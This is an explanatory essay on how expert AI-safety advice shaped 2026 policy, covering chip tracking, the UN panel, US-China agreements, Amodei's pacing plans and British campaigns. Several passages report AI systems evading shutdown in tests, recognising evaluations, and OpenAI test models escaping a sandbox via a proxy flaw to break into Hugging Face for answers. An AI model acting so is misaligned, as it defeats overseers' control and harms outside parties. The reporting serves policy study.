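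The bill gained support because of a scandal that had little to do with its technical merits. In November, reports appeared about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under criminal investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws. Foster told reporters that the scandal had increased support among colleagues.

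By then the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, along with two other measures on chip exports. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include all three in the final text, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress must still pass the act and the president must sign it. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

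If it passes, the law will help officials find chips but won't let them switch off smuggled ones. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require an advanced chip to confirm it had a valid licence before connecting. That would be closer to what Aarne, Fist and Withers originally had in mind, and would probably revive the security objection in a stronger form.

### What lawmakers copied and what they dropped

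| Idea | Ready to copy | Legal vehicle | Lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A single number | An executive order, an EU act in its final negotiations and a Californian bill | A formula for lowering the number automatically |
| Code of Practice | Nothing complete, so the AI Office appointed authors | An act that already required a code | Performance indicators and some compulsory risks |
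| Chip location | A method that researchers had described but chip makers disputed | The annual defence act | The requirement that the evidence come from the chip |

The compute threshold spread fastest because officials could adopt it without agreeing on the theory behind it, and because a power of ten can be written into any law in one sentence. This also made the number easy to copy without the caveats. Researchers had warned that the threshold would need to fall, but lawmakers turned this into a general instruction to review it. California had the most time to consider alternatives and still adopted the figure from 2023.

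The code began with much less text but from a stronger legal position. Companies already had duties under the AI Act, and signing the code was a way to clarify them, which probably explains why companies signed a document that still required outside testing. Performance indicators would have made the same commitments easier to enforce, and therefore riskier to sign.

Lawmakers could keep the goal of tracking chips without deciding whether the technology was ready. This won more of their support, and it lets the Commerce Department start with inspections while engineers improve the signals. But the law may produce mainly paperwork if companies can choose the weakest method.

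The type of law or order also affects how long a rule lasts. The American order took effect as soon as Biden signed it, and Trump needed only his own signature to cancel it less than 15 months later. The AI Act would be harder for lawmakers to undo. Congress has passed the US defence act every year for half a century, so it attracts bills that might not pass alone. But opponents can still remove measures at the last stage, as Nvidia and the White House did with another chip bill in 2025.

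## What have governments done with expert advice at the international level?

Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have turned some of the researchers' ideas into rules, or are close to doing so. Governments have agreed on much less with each other. By December 2026, states had created new bodies to assess AI and new channels for discussing it, but neither the United States nor China had agreed to slow its development.

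### Two scientific assessments

Governments followed expert advice most closely when experts recommended setting up new sources of advice. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI, and the next year its members proposed a standing scientific panel and a forum where every country could discuss the panel's findings. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating both by consensus on 26 August 2025.

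That consensus had ended by February 2026, when the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which made delegations take a public position. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 people. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied, and no country could have more than two members. The United States and China each have two, while Russia and Iran have one each. Members must disclose their financial and professional interests, and the UN has no power to review or approve what they write.

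The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can't examine military AI or set rules. It published its first findings on 1 July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also found that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

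The AI panel's main message to governments is that they face an "evidence dilemma". Officials need evidence before they make big decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The diplomats who wrote the Montreal Protocol dealt with the same problem by agreeing on cuts early and revising them later, but the AI panel can't recommend that solution.

The International AI Safety Report, an older project, does similar work. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, chairs it too. About a hundred experts write it, with advice from people nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It covers only general-purpose AI, mainly what the systems can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. Its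 writers don't recommend policies either.

The Safety Report covers a narrower subject, so its writers can go further into technical questions. The UN panel must also cover child safety, farming, jobs and culture, but it has the authority of the General Assembly behind it, and governments that had no part in the Bletchley summit helped create it. The two projects agree on a good deal. Experts who met in July to discuss the summer's summits noticed that both projects had found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

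### What the Geneva meeting did with the findings

The new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the scientific panel one hour on the first morning. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented the findings but made no recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

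The delegates couldn't have adopted rules, because the Dialogue has no power to regulate. The two ambassadors who chaired it later published a summary of the discussion. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, the need for more skills and infrastructure, human rights, and child protection.

Governments' priorities help explain this. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' order is reasonable for a country that has neither frontier developers to regulate nor engineers to inspect them. The United States, which has most of the frontier developers, sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.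 The European Commission's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline, which the panel exists to provide.

The panel may have influenced the agenda. Several participants in the July discussion thought its report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to safety and security, though others found the Geneva debate too abstract to produce results. No government is known to have changed a policy because of the report, which was preliminary. The first full version is due in 2027.

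The ozone panels had a big advantage over the AI panel. They reported to governments that had already accepted limits and a procedure for tightening them, so a new finding could lead directly to a new limit. The AI panel reports to the Dialogue, which has no agreed limits to adjust. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly renews that mandate, the Dialogue could end before the panel's three-year term does.

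Advice can also drop out of leaders' statements after an international body has adopted it. The G7's reporting framework, to which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's centre had contributed questions, was updated in May 2026. The next month, the G7 leaders met in France with the heads of several AI companies and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process behind the framework.

### A request for brakes

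On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

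This was a modest request that didn't call for a pause, propose a threshold, or specify what the tools should be. That helped it attract signatories who disagree with each other. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that a Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed anyway, reasoning that a plan would still be better than panic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped companies would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

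*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. The White House met leading AI companies a week later, but the purpose was to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The confusion predated the letter. Trump's June order on frontier models had invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

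Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September, after Amodei had called for one more directly. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, the proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
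2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the general idea. Two days later, Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation.

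### The summit and the accord

Within three weeks of that essay, however, the US government had made two agreements that looked a little like parts of Amodei's plan.

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model attacked a Chinese company, for example, Washington might have to report it immediately, only if Beijing asked, or not at all.

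The second agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of other technology companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. The text is one page long and describes four layers of control:

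- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. It leaves room for future laws but contains little detail about them. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor, so the six companies choose their own, and it sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices.

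These checks could be useful, since a good auditor may notice a badly secured test environment and a board committee makes it harder for executives to ignore the warning. But they're weaker than what Amodei had asked for. An evaluator who works inside the company all year can see how it trains a model, while an auditor may see only what the company prepares for the visit. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

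### A letter about containment

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, said on 13 October that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Their letter, about AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks, was much more specific than the employees' letter. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Until governments created this body, they wanted developers to isolate new models from outside networks and let independent experts oversee the tests.

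The demand for isolation came directly from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking problems in an environment that was supposed to be closed. According to The Decoder, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a server that passes material between the test machines and the outside, and then gave themselves enough privileges to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A physically separate, or air-gapped, network would have had no proxy to attack.

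An air gap is a strong safeguard for testing and costs little compared with training a frontier model, but it doesn't protect against a model that hides its abilities during the test and uses them after release. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, didn't sign the letter. He thinks the incidents show poor engineering more than an existential danger to humanity. An engineer who agrees with him could still support the letter, since better containment would also remedy poor engineering.

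News reports placed several government statements beside the letter, but Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) shows that two of them came before it and so were not replies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. On 11 October, two days before the scientists published the letter, the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, which restored the institute's access.

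Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, has been discussing an international "technology stability board", according to iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*. No government is known to have come closer to creating the proposed body, but the board is still an idea, and iXBT presents it as a parallel effort. The US-China incident channel overlaps slightly with the register, but it is private, involves only two countries, and already existed on paper when the scientists wrote.

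Bengio's signature also gives governments that dislike the UN panel's findings an easier way to dismiss them. In July, Bengio and Ressa had refused to make recommendations so that nobody could call the evidence political. Three months later, Bengio was asking governments for a new international body. This broke no rule, because panel members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio's views were already well known.

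### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed plan, this time for American legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier".

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details of the proposal. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. If a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match, someone would have the authority to stop its training or use. States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for any damage it caused.

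The speed limit is the most original part. A company that had trained a significantly stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months, the wait would make each cycle a third to a half longer. If automated research cut a generation to one month, the wait would make each cycle three to four times as long. These are upper estimates, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the rule would slow development most when the danger it addresses is greatest. But lawmakers would have to define "significantly stronger", and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

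Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to test a 14-day waiting period. The test is useful, but it won't show that a company can operate under the rule, because 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in the law.

Some politicians wanted much stricter limits on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had already complained that the September essay "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI, as ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November plan by promoting a bill, drafted with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes a pause or a ban, arguing that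 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Congress also had similar ideas before Amodei's plan. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the government license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". If Congress passes a law like this in 2027, Amodei's plan may have helped, but it won't have been the source of the idea.

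The US government has done one of the other things Amodei asked for, but it already had its own reasons to do so. Both essays call for strict controls on the export of AI chips to China, and the November plan would also stop Chinese customers from renting computing power in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on both exports and rentals on 16 November, two weeks before the second essay. The United States had already restricted chip sales to China for years, and the scandal over Nvidia had just made stricter controls more urgent.

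### China's position

Chinese President Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI should always stay "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023 already contained this principle, so his statement wasn't a concession to Trump or to the scientists who wrote letters in 2026. The initiative also opposed using technological monopolies and export restrictions to hold other countries back.

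China prefers to pursue this through institutions in which it has a large say. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation at the same conference. The plan covers eight areas, including security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. China also supports the UN process. A centre at Fudan University describes the scientific panel as a source of facts for all countries, and the Dialogue as a place where they can speak on equal terms.

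Beijing is suspicious of American proposals for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation isn't fair to the whole essay, much of which would slow American companies first, but there is a real problem behind it. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while losing access to better chips, and says openly that a slowdown must not let China catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the restrictions meant to prevent that. A Chinese official could refuse those terms even while accepting all the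 warnings about dangerous AI.

#### How Chinese scientists reach policymakers

Chinese researchers rarely publish open letters to their government. They have more direct routes to it:

- **Expert committees.** In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University. It published principles for AI that same year and ethical norms in 2021.
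- **Lectures to the leadership.** The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, holds study sessions with outside experts. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture on AI in April 2025. Xi told the same session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.
- **Standards bodies.** Researchers and companies help the national cybersecurity standards committee write its AI safety framework. The second version, from September 2025, treats the loss of human control as a risk that developers should prepare for.

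The International Dialogues on AI Safety connect these people with foreign scientists. The meetings began in Britain in October 2023, and regular participants include Bengio, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, Chinese and Western researchers together asked for an international body to make sure states adopted basic precautions, such as registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that would trigger a response. The scientists who wrote in October 2026 were repeating part of that request.

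It is hard to tell how much these meetings have influenced Beijing. The official documents that mention loss of control came out after the Dialogues began, and participants such as Xue Lan advise the government directly. This suggests some influence, but Chinese ministries don't publish drafts or explain who proposed what, so outsiders can't trace the wording as they can with the EU's code. Even without the meetings, Chinese researchers would have read the same papers and watched the same models improve. The evidence shows at most that senior Chinese scientists hold these concerns and have access to officials, and that official language has moved toward their views.

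### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The public account comes from the American side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of it in the same interview, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second.

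Some researchers had asked for something similar. The red-lines call of 2025, for instance, gave examples of uses that governments should ban. But the two governments had their own precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends that statement to other military decisions. It doesn't slow the development of AI, and Bessent said competition between the two countries would continue.

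### Which measures can researchers take credit for?

The table compares what experts requested with the closest thing governments have done. "Met" means that governments did what the experts asked and a public record connects the two. "Echoed" means that governments did something similar, but it was weaker than the request or nobody has shown a connection between the two.

| Request | Closest government action | Result |
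|---|---|---|
| A UN scientific panel and global forum (UN advisory body, 2024) | The General Assembly created both in 2025 | Met |
| An international effort to build tools for pacing AI (July letter) | US-China dialogue on risks and benefits | Echoed faintly |
| Evaluators with employee-like access (Amodei, September) | Outside auditors under the voluntary accord | Echoed, with the incidents as another explanation |
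| Coordination with China (Amodei, September) | Dialogue and incident channel | Echoed, with the incidents as another explanation |
| Strict chip controls (Amodei, September and November) | New export restrictions on 16 November | Done, but for other reasons |
| An international body, isolated testing and an incident register (October letter) | None | Not met |
| A wait before new models help build their successors (Amodei, November) | None | Not met so far |
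| Bans on certain military uses (red-lines call, 2025) | Understanding on human involvement | Echoed, with an earlier agreement as another explanation |

The security incidents of 2026 probably influenced the American response more than any letter did. Members of Congress introduced a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" on 23 July, five days before the employees published their letter. The sponsors of a separate bill on controlling AI agents cited the Hugging Face break-in as their reason. Under the White House accord, companies must make sure their models don't hack other systems by accident, which is what OpenAI's models had done.

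The incidents also prompted the researchers to write. OpenAI disclosed the break-in a week before the employees' letter, Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for the September essay, and the October letter was almost entirely about it. A government that acts soon after a letter may therefore be responding to the same news as the researchers, rather than to the letter.

A rough way to separate the effect of expert advice from the effect of the incidents is to check whether governments adopted measures that a worried official would be unlikely to think of without help. Anyone who reads that an AI system has broken into a company will think of better testing, outside checks and a way to phone the other side. Suggesting a waiting period between generations of AI, or tools for slowing every frontier company at once, takes more knowledge of how developers build AI. Governments adopted versions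 of the obvious measures and none of the specialised ones, as we would expect if the incidents were the main influence.

This test could underestimate the researchers' influence. They had been warning about such behaviour for years, and without those warnings officials might have treated the break-in as an ordinary software fault, as LeCun still does. Researchers also advise governments privately, and their memos may have influenced the accord or the summit without any public record. These possibilities don't show that the researchers had influence, but they are reasons not to rule it out.

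International advice also takes time. The UN panel published its first findings nearly two years after experts had proposed it, even though it has no power over anybody. At the start of December, the October letter was less than eight weeks old and Amodei's legislative plan was only days old.

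## What persuades officials to use a proposal?

Nobody can test what governments would have done in 2026 without the researchers' letters. Economists have come closer to such a test with mayors and city departments. They could measure whether research changed what officials did, though the policies they studied were small, such as reminders to pay tax.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors resemble heads of government in that they have considerable power over policy, though only at the local level.

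The first study tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Each official had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give up some of them to learn the result of a real evaluation. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They valued large studies more than small ones and generally moved their estimates towards the result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

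The second experiment tested whether mayors would adopt a policy after hearing evidence for it. At a national convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors, out of 1,818, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter summarised trials showing that such letters work, and the mayors received a short printed brief. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

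Mayors who chose to attend may already have been more open to new ideas. Because the invitations were random, researchers can avoid this bias by comparing all the mayors they invited with all those they didn't, then adjusting for the share who came. Since 37.9% of invited mayors attended, a ten-point effect of attending corresponds to an effect of about four points for being invited.

Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was cheap and simple. The host was also an association the mayors already trusted. The experiment can't show that the evidence itself persuaded them, because no group of mayors heard the same recommendation without the evidence.

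### Why US cities dropped successful trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied cities that had tested a policy themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a new version of a letter, email or similar message, such as a request to pay an overdue traffic fine. City staff had helped design the messages and had already cleared the legal and political obstacles. From March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved to find out whether it had adopted the new version.

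Departments had done so after only 27% of the trials. The table shows what made adoption more or less likely.

| Trials | Adopted | Compared with | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% | The message was new | 12% |
| The city's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% | The contact had left | 19% |
| The largest third of effects | 38% | The smallest third | 17% |
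| A positive, statistically significant result | 30% | A negative result | 25% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a message that had done worse than the old one as one that had clearly worked. They seemed more likely to adopt messages with larger effects, but that difference could be due to chance. By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had sent a similar message before the trial. Academics and staff of similar units had expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

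DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it, and adopting the new version only means changing the words. A new letter needs a new routine. When cities failed to adopt a new message, they had usually stopped sending anything rather than chosen a different message. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so a shortage of money doesn't explain it. City employees said the most useful help would be for their leaders to make adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

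### How far this applies to treaties

A city can send out tax reminders without another city's consent, but an AI treaty would need both the United States and China to make large sacrifices, and nobody could run a trial of it first. The adoption rates are therefore a poor guide to a treaty's chances, which are probably lower. Even though the messages in the American study were cheap, local and already approved, cities dropped most of them.

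The finding about existing routines seems more likely to apply to AI rules, and it fits what has happened so far. Experts wrote the EU's code to meet a requirement already in the AI Act. The chip-tracking bill had its best chance when senators attached it to a defence act that Congress passes every year. Researchers who want officials to use their work could start by finding out which documents those officials are due to revise.

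The MIRI draft requires a new council, technical body and corps of inspectors, so it is more like the letters that cities stopped sending. This doesn't make it a worse proposal, because existing procedures can only achieve so much. For example, no amendment to the US defence act could bind China.

### Relevance, quality and fairness

David Cash and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in 2003, after studying how science and technology reach people who make decisions about the environment. They argued that information is more likely to influence decisions if it has three qualities:

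- **Salience.** It is relevant to a decision that somebody has to make, and arrives in time.
- **Credibility.** The evidence and arguments are scientifically sound.
- **Legitimacy.** The people who produced it were fair and respected the different values and interests of those affected.

Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, involving more interested parties may make an assessment more legitimate but lead scientists to suspect that politics has shaped the result.

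The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was highly salient to officials in the autumn of 2023 because they were writing an order and needed a number, but its scientific basis was much weaker. Conversely, an excellent paper on cryptographic proofs may be no use to an adviser whose minister is giving a speech on child safety.

Legitimacy is especially hard to establish for a treaty because governments that distrust each other must all accept its source. In 1959, each side trusted its own seismologists but doubted the other's. AI researchers face a similar problem. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, observed after a summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles see "AGI", or human-level AI, as an American imperialist idea. Chinese officials may resist a treaty written by a Californian nonprofit even if its calculations are correct.

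### A solution ready when attention comes

To study when governments take up proposals, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed American officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that governments rarely identify a problem and then look for the best solution. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that develop largely separately: problems that get attention, policies that specialists are working on, and politics, including elections and the public mood.

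Major change becomes likely when problems, proposals and politics come together in what Kingdon calls a policy window. A disaster or a new government can open one, but it usually closes soon. Specialists who already have a proposal can attach it to the problem, while anyone who starts writing then will probably be too late. Before the window opens, specialists have to spend years getting other people used to the idea. Proposals are more likely to survive if they are technically feasible, fit the values of the people who must approve them and don't cost too much.

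The test-ban negotiations of 1994 fit Kingdon's theory well, because the seismologists had finished most of their network design before diplomats needed it. But Kingdon studied one country's government. An international agreement needs policy windows to open in several countries at roughly the same time, and an event that alarms one government may look to another like an opportunity to get ahead.

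### Advising in private

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA describes three ways to approach an official. The first is the "bazooka", in which a researcher delivers an urgent message regardless of what the official wants to talk about. This may be reasonable in a parliament, where the researcher can try hundreds of other members, but it is riskier in a ministry, where three or four people who know each other well may make all the decisions.

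Segerie came to prefer acting as a "useful assistant". The researcher finds out what the official is working on that month, then sends a short note or introduces the official to somebody helpful. The note might point out that another official document already uses a certain phrase, so repeating it carries little political risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the researcher's own concerns. The researcher has then become a trusted adviser, Segerie's third role, and can speak more frankly.

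Most of CeSIA's work is private advice of this kind, and its additions to the Hiroshima AI Process show why such advice can succeed. Officials were already preparing questions for companies, so CeSIA only had to improve the list. Similarly, the American cities were willing to change a letter they were going to send anyway.

A reader who works in the same French circles as Segerie objected that credit is very hard to assign, and that the successes Segerie described probably didn't come from CeSIA. Segerie replied that the essay had left the question open, but added a statement that the centre had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms where the important decisions were made. A colleague had also suggested that public campaigns created the pressure that insiders then used. Outsiders can check that the Hiroshima questions exist, but not whether someone else would have added them.

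The reader's second objection was that outsiders cannot correct work done in private. The reader added that advisers who want to stay trusted have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, so they may slow down the changes they wanted. The reader proposed that advisers explain their reasoning openly, so that trust in them depends on whether they turn out to be right. Segerie accepts part of this and warns that an adviser who never raises the real dangers risks becoming a sycophant.

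### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, works much more openly. It briefs as many lawmakers as it can and asks each of them to take a public position. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Lawmakers attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the meetings were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

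The team began with no contacts in Parliament. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed the campaign's statement, supporters began introducing their colleagues and progress sped up.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three full-time staff had done most of the work. After a meeting, 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed. The statement gained about 94 new supporters a year. Among the eight British campaigns chosen for comparison, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year, and Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, averaged about 45 politicians a year.

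The authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge that signatures aren't the same as policy. The conversion rate is also probably higher than it would be among all politicians, because those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more interested in it than those who decline.

The statement's wording also matters. It mentions the risk of extinction, but its only request is that the government keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing the party's policy.

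#### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI then asked for much more. According to its *Campaign Statement*, it had already written a complete bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and shown it to the prime minister's office. On 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would ban superintelligence, restrict the resources needed to develop it and promote an international prohibition. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities.

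More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A bill of this kind has little chance of passing without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue.

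In Kingdon's terms, everyone was paying attention to the problem and the solution was ready, but the politics weren't favourable. Less drastic proposals did better that autumn. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants incident and near-miss reporting by companies, better protection for whistleblowers, and a new regulator that can pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

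On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester compact" on keeping AI under human control. The AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

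The 140 briefings may have contributed to what a few trusted experts seemed to achieve in days. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, and a prime minister can speak about losing control of AI more easily when more than a hundred politicians have already done so. The summer's incidents would have helped everyone make their case. Burnham's plan also hasn't been carried out yet.

The choice between private and public work depends partly on the country. Segerie thinks France's executive dominates its AI policy, so a well-informed adviser there can help far more than an ordinary member of parliament. In Britain, by contrast, ministers come from Parliament and depend on its support. Private access can also disappear after an election, while a cross-party coalition is more likely to survive one.

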